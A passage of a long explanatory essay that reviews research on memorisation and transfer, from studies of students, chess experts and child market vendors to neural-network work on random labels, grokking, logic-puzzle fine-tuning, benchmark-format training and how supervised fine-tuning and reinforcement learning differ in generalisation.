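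A 2010 experiment by Andrew Butler was more encouraging. Students answered questions about passages on topics such as bat and bird wings, and received feedback that explained the underlying ideas. A week later they answered questions from another field, such as how an aircraft with wings modelled on a bat's would differ from a jet fighter. They scored 24 percentage points higher on topics they had been quizzed on than on topics they had only reread. Butler's students had practised the concept that each new question required and had it explained to them, whereas Agarwal's fact quizzes covered points that students might not have needed for the harder questions.

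### What experts have stored

Although memorised facts do little by themselves, experts know many of them. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared, though later studies found that a small one remains. The master had stored thousands of familiar patterns, and so could take in half a dozen pieces as a single unit, but didn't have a better memory in general.

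Stored patterns also help people notice that a solution they already know fits a new problem, which most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed to do. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics students to sort textbook problems into groups. Undergraduates tended to put ramp problems together and spring problems together. Doctoral students had learned to look for the law that would solve each problem and grouped them that way, so a ramp problem and a spring problem could go together because both called for the conservation of energy.

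Memorised facts also leave more attention for the rest of a problem. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a pupil who doesn't know the multiplication table and has to work out 8 × 7 may lose track of the question.

These findings aren't an argument for rote learning, because the doctoral students had organised their knowledge around principles, which is close to what understanding means. Studies of experts also can't show how people become experts. People with a talent for physics may both learn more of it and sort problems better. The chess master's failure with random positions suggests that stored patterns help an expert with new games of chess but not with anything else.

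### Practice in choosing a method

Most textbooks group exercises by topic. If a worksheet has ten problems about the area of a circle, a pupil can stop reading by the third and just put the radius into πr². In an exam, the same pupil may have to find the length of a fence round a pond 6 metres across (about 18.8 metres) and then the size of a cover for it (about 28.3 square metres). The pupil has memorised both formulas but got no practice from the worksheet in choosing between them.

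In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), Doug Rohrer and colleagues tested mixed practice as a simple remedy with 787 seventh-graders in 54 American classes. For four months, some classes received worksheets that mixed different kinds of problem, while the others received the same problems grouped by kind. All the classes then did one mixed review sheet. On a surprise test a month later, pupils who had received the mixed worksheets averaged 61% and the others 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations.

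This is a very large effect for such an easy change, although part of it may come from spreading each topic over several weeks, which also aids memory. The test used the same kinds of problem as the worksheets, so the pupils had become better at choosing and carrying out methods they already knew, which is near transfer. The trial didn't test how they would cope with a problem that none of those methods fits.

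The result suggests that exam drill in China is less rote than people usually assume. Mock exams also mix topics, so a student who works through a hundred of them practises choosing a method as well as applying it.

Comparing examples can help for a similar reason. In experiments published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak had people read two stories with the same underlying solution and describe what the stories had in common. They were more likely to solve the radiation problem without a hint than people who had read only one such story, and those who stated the shared principle clearly did best. Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner (1999) found that management students who compared two business cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy the cases illustrated in a later negotiation as students who read the same cases one at a time.

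The technique works in ordinary lessons too. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star (2007) gave 70 seventh-graders pairs of worked solutions to algebra equations. Pupils who saw two methods side by side became better at solving equations, and more flexible in how they solved them, than pupils who studied the methods on separate pages. The two groups understood the concepts about equally well. Chinese teaching with variation relies on the same kind of comparison.

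### Market sums and school sums

*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi with 471 pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. Most of the working children also went to school.

Researchers posing as customers bought unusual amounts of two goods from child vendors. A child might have to price 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees, add the two (16 + 21 = 37), and give change from a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the children got the total right by their second try, and most did it in their heads. Only 32% could do a written division of a three-digit number by a one-digit number, which Indian schools teach in grade 4. When the researchers read out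 a similar division problem, only 3% solved it, so trouble with reading does not explain the low score.

The pupils from the schools had the opposite difficulty, as the results from Delhi show:

| | Market children | School pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division | 45% | 59% |
| Correct total and change in a sale | 85% | 10% |
| Word problem about shopping, first try | 36% | 1% |

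The pupils made their sale in a pretend market, with a time limit and no paper. This was unfamiliar to them, so the word problem is a fairer test. In it, a boy called Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market and buys two vegetables, and the pupils had to work out how much money he had left. Pupils see problems like this at school all the time, but they could not use paper here either, and almost none found the answer.

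Banerjee and colleagues checked whether the market children had simply memorised their prices. In Delhi, 96% could work out the cost of their own goods at the usual price, and 88% could still do it at a new price. The figure fell to 69% when the problem added a second item, and to 61% when it also changed how the goods were sold, for example by the piece instead of by weight. The children were clearly doing more than recalling prices, but they did worse as the problems moved away from their daily business.

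Other explanations also failed. Paying for correct answers made no difference to either group. Encouragement made the market children less anxious but didn't improve their subtraction. Hints to imagine an abstract problem as a sale, or to round the numbers, didn't help either. In the radiation problem, by contrast, a hint was nearly all that people lacked. Gick and Holyoak's participants already had the whole solution, while the market children may have needed to rebuild their method for a new kind of problem.

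Many market children broke hard sums into easier ones, so that 11 × 43 became 10 × 43 plus 43. Many pupils worked out 24 × 8 by adding a column of eight 24s, or by drawing tally marks and counting them. The pupils had learned a procedure that worked, but it was too slow to combine with other steps. More memorised arithmetic would probably have helped them, since anyone who knows 8 × 20 and 8 × 4 by heart can find 24 × 8 with one addition.

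The market children who still attended school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the problem about Vishal. Abhijit Banerjee told MIT News that the revelation for him was "that the one doesn't translate into the other".

Some of what the market children and the school pupils knew did carry over to the other kind of problem. The market children solved 64% of spoken abstract addition and multiplication problems, and 72% when the same numbers came with a concrete setting. With paper and unlimited time, pupils in Delhi correctly answered 96% of questions about imaginary sales. Transfer failed mainly when a problem required several steps or a method that the child had never mastered. The children were also not randomly assigned to markets or schools, and in one of the Delhi comparisons the pupils were on average a full grade ahead, so the groups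 differed in more than where they had learned to calculate.

Transfer can fail even between closely related skills. *Does Multi-Component Strategy Training Improve Calculation Fluency* (2018) reports that low-performing pupils who learned better strategies for addition did not become more fluent at subtraction. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (2023), a review, describes arithmetic as a collection of partly separate skills, such as calculating, estimating and solving word problems. A child can be strong in almost any one of these skills and weak in another.

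### The dispute over far transfer

Researchers largely agree on the conditions for near transfer. People need to have learned the material well, and it helps if the new problem calls for the same answer or method. They also need to notice the similarity. A hint can help them do so, as can having compared examples or practised choosing between methods. Memorisation can supply the material, but does little by itself to help people recognise when to use it.

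There is less evidence for far transfer, in which learning one skill improves performance at a very different one. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies that tested whether learning chess or music, or training working memory, made people better at mathematics or reasoning. The gains shrank to almost nothing in the better-designed studies, where the comparison group also did something new and engaging. Bao and colleagues similarly found that Chinese science students reasoned no better than American students, despite knowing far more physics.

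Ronny Scherer and colleagues (2019) combined studies of people who had learned computer programming and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation on other tasks, including mathematics and creative thinking. Schooling as a whole also appears to have broad effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people, using methods such as comparing people born before and after a country raised its school-leaving age. They estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points.

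These findings conflict less than they seem to. Twelve years of school teach far more than a course of chess lessons, and an IQ test shares some elements with schoolwork, such as words, numbers and sitting still to answer questions. But nobody knows whether schooling raises IQ through memorised knowledge, practice in reading and reasoning, or something else, so we can't tell from the IQ gains what memorisation contributes.

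## Can an AI model memorise its training examples and still learn general rules?

A single network can store the answers to individual training examples and also learn a rule that works on new ones. Researchers have watched the rule replace the stored answers in small networks. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned a rule.

### Three kinds of error

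Suppose that a model f has trained on n examples, each consisting of a question x and its correct answer y. Its training error is the share of those examples that it still gets wrong:

training error = (number of training examples with f(x) ≠ y) / n

Its test error is the probability that it gets a new question wrong when the question comes from the training distribution, D:

test error = P(f(x) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn from D

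If the model later faces questions from a different distribution, D′, what matters is its error under distribution shift:

shift error = P(f(x) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn from D′

Researchers usually estimate test error by setting aside some examples at random before training. This doesn't measure the shift error, because the examples they set aside resemble the training examples.

The fencing problems show how far the two can diverge. Imagine a model that trains on 1,000 questions about rectangular pens, of which 980 have a fence on all four sides and 20 have a wall along one side. It learns the rule for four-sided fences and stores the answers to the 20 wall questions one by one, so its training error is zero. It also gets every new question about a four-sided fence right. But it gets every new wall question wrong, because the rule doesn't apply and it has no stored answer. Its error then depends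 only on the mix of questions:

Test error (2% with a wall): 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 2%

Shift error (50% with a wall): 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 50%

### Networks that fit random labels

Learning theory traditionally treated memorisation as the opposite of generalisation (doing well on new examples). A model with too few adjustable values to store all the answers can reach a low training error only by finding a pattern, whereas a model big enough to store them all could do so by memorising alone.

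Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this reasoning can't explain why large networks work. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. A picture of a frog might now carry the label "truck". Since nothing connected the pictures with their labels any more, a network could get the training examples right only by memorising them. The table shows the results for a network with about 1.6 million adjustable values:

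| Labels in training | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

With ten categories, guessing would achieve 10%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network still fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

The networks in the two rows had the same size and design and were trained in the same way. Each could have memorised all its training examples, yet one generalised well and the other not at all, so the capacity to memorise doesn't determine whether a network generalises. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, because the usual explanation for good generalisation was that the model is too simple to fit arbitrary data. A penalty on large internal values, a common safeguard against memorising, doesn't solve the puzzle either, since it changed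 accuracy on new pictures by only about 0.3 percentage points.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted every training example, but their accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. They had evidently learned the pattern that remained in the data and memorised the exceptions to it.

### Why rare examples are worth memorising

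Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, went further and argued that the best possible accuracy can require memorisation. He measures it by comparing training with and without a given example:

memorisation = P(right on the example after training with it) − P(right on it after training without it)

If a model labels a picture correctly in 95% of training runs that include the picture and in 15% of those that don't, the value is 0.80. A value near zero means the model could work out the label from the other examples.

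Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 animal pictures, only one of which shows a kiwi, a bird that looks like a small furry mammal. Without this picture, the model would classify kiwis as mammals. Memorising it is worthwhile if one in 10,000 future pictures shows a kiwi, and almost pointless if only one in a million does. But a single picture isn't enough to determine how common kiwis will be.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the pictures are one-offs like this. Half belong to kinds that make up one in 10,000 future pictures each, and half to kinds that make up one in a million. If the model gets all these kinds wrong unless it memorises them, then memorising all the one-offs improves its accuracy by

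500 × 1/10,000 + 500 × 1/1,000,000 = 5.05%

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first 500 examples, but the model can't distinguish them from the others, so it has to memorise the useless ones too.

Feldman's general result has the same form:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-offs that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in training. In his numerical example there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. If there are ten categories, a model that guesses gets nine in ten one-offs wrong, which costs it

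0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 7%

on top of a lowest possible error of about 15%.

Feldman also points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much a model can depend on any one example. One such method reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. But these methods also add random noise during training, which could explain some of the drop.

The argument applies only where a model can't work out the answer from the other examples. If a rule covers the rare cases, a model that has learned the rule doesn't need to memorise them. The benefit is also near transfer, since a memorised example of a kiwi helps with other kiwis. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

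### Grokking: from stored answers to a rule

In Feldman's account, a model continues to need the examples it has memorised. But a network can also memorise its examples and later learn a rule that makes the stored answers unnecessary.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97, in which the numbers start again at 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 = 13. The networks received each number as a bare symbol, with no indication that 60 comes after 59. In one experiment, a network trained on half of all possible divisions got nearly all of them right within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, but got nearly all of those right by about step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

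*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what had changed inside such a network. The network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and the rule it found resembles adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°. The hour at 60° is 2, so 9 + 5 = 2.

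The network's clock has 113 marks instead of twelve. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score:

score = cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = k × 360°/113

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer, but if k were 1, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five clocks that turn at different speeds, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer one above it about −2.

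Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network's calculation. Without the five clocks its performance fell to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. They then used the same technique on earlier versions of the network to follow its training, counted in passes through the training sums:

1. **Up to about pass 1,400**, the network stored the training answers. It did not yet use the five clocks.
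2. **From about 1,400 to 9,400**, it gradually built up the clocks. Removing them did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums, although it still got most new sums wrong.
3. **From about 9,400 to 14,000**, the stored answers faded, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The network had already learned the rule alongside the stored answers before its test results jumped in the last phase. Someone who saw only those results would have thought that it suddenly learned the rule in that phase.

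#### What drives the change

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a method that keeps pushing a network's internal values towards zero during training. Once the network gets all the training sums right, it can still reduce these values by switching to the clock rule, which needs smaller values than storing thousands of separate answers does. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step experiment, so it can't be the whole explanation. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general theory. It proves that networks in an early stage of training, when they behave like a simpler kind of model, can't generalise on modular addition without seeing a fixed share of all possible sums. Later the networks leave this stage and can reach solutions that need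 far fewer examples.

The amount of training data also affects when networks generalise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the possible sums, because with larger shares the networks generalised without a delay. But more data don't always help. Power and colleagues' networks memorised the examples and never found a rule for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the cases.

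Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe grokking as a race between memorising and finding the rule. To time memorisation alone, they gave networks random answers to learn, as Zhang and colleagues had done. The number of passes this took depended on f, the share of the network's storage capacity that the data would fill:

passes needed to memorise ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

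This gives about 37 passes if the data would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 1,000 if they would fill two fifths. Larger networks therefore memorise the same data much faster, and tend to do so before they find the rule. Smaller networks often generalised without delay, even when they had enough room to store every answer, so not every network has to memorise its training data before it learns a rule.

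#### Grokking in large language models

Unlike these networks, large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. They also can't store much of it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the capacity of one family of models at about 3.6 bits per adjustable value, from experiments on models with up to 1.5 billion values. If the estimate holds at 7 billion values, a model of that size could store about 3 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of a training collection with trillions of words. In these experiments, models memorised until they were full, and then memorised less about particular texts as they began to generalise.

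In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion adjustable values, by examining ten versions saved during training. The model learned to predict different groups of training texts well at different times, and its results on related test questions improved later. The researchers found no single moment at which the whole model began to generalise. The model had to learn to predict many more texts well before its results improved in mathematics and programming than in common-sense questions.

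This is weaker evidence than the clock rule. Li and colleagues count a text as memorised if the model predicts it well and continues to do so, but a model can also do this because it has learned general patterns. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which makes improvement within each group more likely to look sudden. Nanda and colleagues traced how their small model replaced stored answers with a rule, and nobody has yet done this as fully for a large language model.

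### Memorising logic puzzles

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured memorisation and reasoning in the same models, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." Ben can't be a knight, because then both would be knights and Ann's statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," then Ben is the knight and Ann the knave, so a model that has only stored the original answer will be wrong.

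Xie and colleagues calculated a memorisation score from such changes:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change)

A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of them after a change, scores 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

Two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, were fine-tuned on puzzles with between two and eight people. Both got nearly all of the easier training puzzles right, and memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on the hardest. But both also got better at new puzzles, usually including those with more or fewer people than they had trained on, which is a modest distribution shift. As training continued, Llama memorised more puzzles, but of the puzzles it had solved, it failed a smaller share when they were changed.

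The clearest result came from training GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations. The model then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, because eight people can be knights or knaves in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The model also solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five people.

Llama improved even after training on puzzles whose answers were all wrong, so stored answers can't explain the improvement. Each wrong answer misidentified a random selection of the people in the puzzle, so many were still partly correct. GPT-4o mini improved only when no more than about half the answers were wrong.

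All these puzzles share one logical form, so the experiment shows that memorisation didn't prevent near transfer. It doesn't show whether training on such puzzles helps or harms a model's wider abilities.

### Which training documents support an answer?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much individual training documents influenced the answers of two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion adjustable values. They used 80 questions and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' training data. Measuring a document's influence directly would require retraining the model without it, which would take far too much computing, so they used a mathematical approximation.

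Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Ruis and colleagues then checked whether the answer appeared in any of the 500 most influential documents:

| Model | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion | 30% | 0% |

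For mathematics questions, the influential documents tended to explain a method. The slope of a line is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), so a line through (2, 3) and (6, 11) has a slope of 8/4 = 2. Documents that gave this formula, or a computer program for it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. The same documents tended to influence the model's answers to every slope question, whatever the numbers, whereas its answer to each factual question depended on largely different documents.

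The models therefore seem to have learned a procedure from worked examples instead of looking up answers. But the sample was a small part of the training data and may have missed rare documents that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to some steps of the mathematical questions, and those documents had little influence. Their questions were also easy, and the procedures transferred only to problems of the same type.

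*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) later tested this idea by first training language models on abstract data that follow simple procedures. It reports that the models then learn better from ordinary text, code and mathematics. The abstract data contain no facts about the world, so stored facts can't explain the benefit.

#### Removing what a model has memorised

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text from a language model called OLMo-2 7B. They identified parts of its calculations that matter little for most text but are especially active when it recites passages from its training data, and deleted them. The model lost some abilities and kept others:

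| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a text it is given | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Reasoning and recitation thus depend on partly separate mechanisms. Arithmetic falls between the two. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The altered model reasoned exactly as before and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised sums like this one, or it may have calculated them with specialised parts that the deletion also damaged. Either way, a model can set up a calculation correctly and still need something more specific to complete it.

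### Can rote learning come first?

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of rote learning in language models in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They had models memorise pairs of invented names, such as a mother and her child, with a symbol between them that gave no clue to how the two people were related. They then briefly trained the models on some of the same pairs with an ordinary question, such as who someone's mother is.

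The models could now answer the question for pairs that had not appeared in this second stage, often in other wordings and languages. More repetition in the first stage helped. In one experiment with 100 invented facts about authors, a model answered 35% of reworded questions correctly after three repetitions in the first stage, 89% after six and 98% after ten. It could already recall every fact after six repetitions, so the improvement from 89% to 98% came from practising facts it already knew.

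This resembles the students Kember describes, who memorise material and work out what it means later. It is also the best evidence here for the argument from China's scores, since the models learned by rote and then used what they had learned. But rote learning was not enough without the second stage, which gave the symbol a meaning. The models also only recalled stored facts under new wordings, which is much less than solving an unfamiliar problem.

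### Compete, coexist or follow one another?

An AI model can memorise its training examples and still learn general rules, depending on the model and its training. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out mathematically when one model can do both. In the paper's setting, most training examples follow a rule and the rest have random answers, much as most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed" while "go" becomes "went". A good model has to apply the rule to new cases and remember the exceptions.

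A model with enough spare capacity can memorise its training examples and still learn general rules. But the two often compete when researchers limit how closely the model fits those examples, because a tighter limit can help it learn the rule but make it forget exceptions. The severity of this conflict depends on the model's design. In experiments with pictures, multi-layer networks that could learn their own ways of representing the pictures largely avoided it.

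Rule learning follows memorisation when memorising is faster and something in the training, such as weight decay, then favours the rule. This order doesn't mean that memorising produced the rule. Song and Ye's smaller networks learned the same kind of rule without memorising first, and a network trained on random labels can memorise them indefinitely without learning a rule, because the labels don't follow one. But memorising first did help in Wu, Das and colleagues' experiments, because the later questions were about the facts the models had memorised.

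## What does training on test-like problems do to a model's wider abilities?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, described two students in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel titled *Ilya Sutskever*. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises all the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said AI models are like the first student, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

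Controlled studies support part of this comparison. Practice on test-like problems can raise a model's score without adding to its knowledge, and narrow practice can make it worse at other tasks. But training on well-chosen mathematics problems has also made models better at programming and science.

### Two claims in one comparison

Sutskever wanted to explain why models did so well on hard tests yet made strange mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model might introduce a second bug into a program while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

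Part of Sutskever's explanation is about how companies choose training tasks. A model's first and longest stage of training uses nearly all the text its developers can get, so there is little for them to choose. For reinforcement learning they have to pick the tasks, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration from the tests they want their next model to do well on. He also claims that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

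The first claim could be true without the second. Anyone who practises questions like those on a test will do better on that test than on other tasks, however well they generalise. To test the second claim, we would need people and models with the same training, which nobody can arrange. Sutskever instead points out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, and that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has but doesn't make its mistakes. He says evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but hardly for mathematics or programming. The controlled studies of training compare models only with other models, so they can't settle the second claim.

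The story of the two students also doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of talent. The second student did very well with a hundredth of the practice, so was presumably more talented, and Sutskever says that such students have "it". Talent could explain the better career even if the other student's extra 9,900 hours did no harm. To find out what the practice did, we would have to compare the same student with and without it. Researchers can make this comparison with AI models by copying a model and training each copy differently.

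### Practising the format of a test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has word problems in school mathematics. They focused on training on the same kind of task as the test, which they consider legitimate or at least unavoidable, rather than on contamination. Developers began to describe such training in late 2023, so the researchers compared models from before and after November of that year.

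Models also score higher when their developers use more computing to train them. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the amount of computing, c marks the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead when the computing is equal. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

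The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a percentage point on each test. Older models gained a great deal from the practice and newer ones little, as we would expect if the newer ones had already had plenty. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created such a lead on purpose, by giving copies of the older models practice. These copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, but the difference disappeared after both groups practised further.

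The researchers also compared the models on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These usually hide the answer options from the model, and its answer is whichever option it rates as the likeliest continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the options were hidden. The newer models' lead apparently came from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge. Contamination can't explain why the lead depended on the format, because the questions were the same in both.

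For models of that period, this is good evidence for Sutskever's suspicion that practice inflates test scores. The evidence is less clear for GSM8K, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can also teach a model mathematics. The study didn't check whether the training harmed other abilities.

### When the rules change

After the first stage of training, developers commonly use one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone supplies. In reinforcement learning it makes its own attempts, and a program rewards the successful ones. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods by training a model under one set of rules and testing it under another. (SFT and RL are the usual abbreviations.)

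One task was a card game in which the player has to make 24 from four cards, using each once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A model trained on two kings, a three and an ace could learn the answer 10 + 10 + 3 + 1 = 24. Under the test's rule, the same sum gives 30, and the model has to find 13 + 13 − 3 + 1 instead. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model gave its moves as compass directions in training, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

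All the models first had some supervised fine-tuning, and then continued with one method or the other. Their accuracy under the changed rules was as follows:

| Task | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, described in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
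| Directions, shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning almost destroyed the model's ability to choose between left and right, which had been quite good before. Reinforcement learning improved the results in every row, though the model still reached only 15% on the card game.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A model trained on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98% of similar puzzles, but none when the instructions renamed the commands 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the researchers kept the new instructions but scored its answers by the old commands, it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instructions, which had never varied in training.

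The remedy was to use random words for the four commands in each training example. The table shows the results for one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Usual commands | Renamed commands | Larger grid with a second box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers only, varied commands | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Worked reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

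As in the sequence of fencing problems, learners notice a feature when it changes. But varying the commands in training also makes the test easier, because one more name for "up" is similar to the hundreds the model has already seen. The puzzles with a larger grid and a second box are a better test of transfer, and there varied commands helped only when combined with worked reasoning.

Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning, but their comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the other model solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on, so the method had not worked well even there. The worked reasoning that the supervised models trained on also came from a model that had been through reinforcement learning, so they were copying methods that reinforcement learning had helped to produce.

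### From mathematics to other subjects

A new name for a command is a small change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training in mathematics helps with other subjects. They trained copies of a model called Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems only. One copy learned to reproduce a stronger model's solutions, and another used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Each figure is an average over four tests:

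| | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, medicine and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Both methods led to better reasoning outside mathematics, which already goes against the idea that such training only produces a narrow specialist. On the other tasks, however, the supervised copy lost more than half its score. Huan and colleagues express the spread as an index:

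transferability = (average relative gain elsewhere / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

On the tasks that need little reasoning, the index was +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for supervised fine-tuning. The +29 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly nine tenths of it comes from a single test of conversation. The score on that test rose from 10 to 28.2, which is a large relative gain because the starting score was low.

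The researchers also examined more than 20 published models and found the same difference between the two methods. Models trained with reinforcement learning had changed less in their internal representations and choice of words, which may be why they kept more of their earlier abilities.

#### Longer and better practice

A year later, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, started with the same model and got the opposite result for supervised fine-tuning. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics examples, the model was much better at mathematics, little better elsewhere, and worse at following instructions. When they went through the examples eight times, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first but later rose above their starting level. As with grokking, anyone who stopped early would have underestimated what the model could learn.

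They also varied the training material:

| Test | Before | Mathematics with long reasoning | Same solutions without the long reasoning | Number game with long reasoning | Solutions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 43.8% | 20.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 53.0% | 38.4% |
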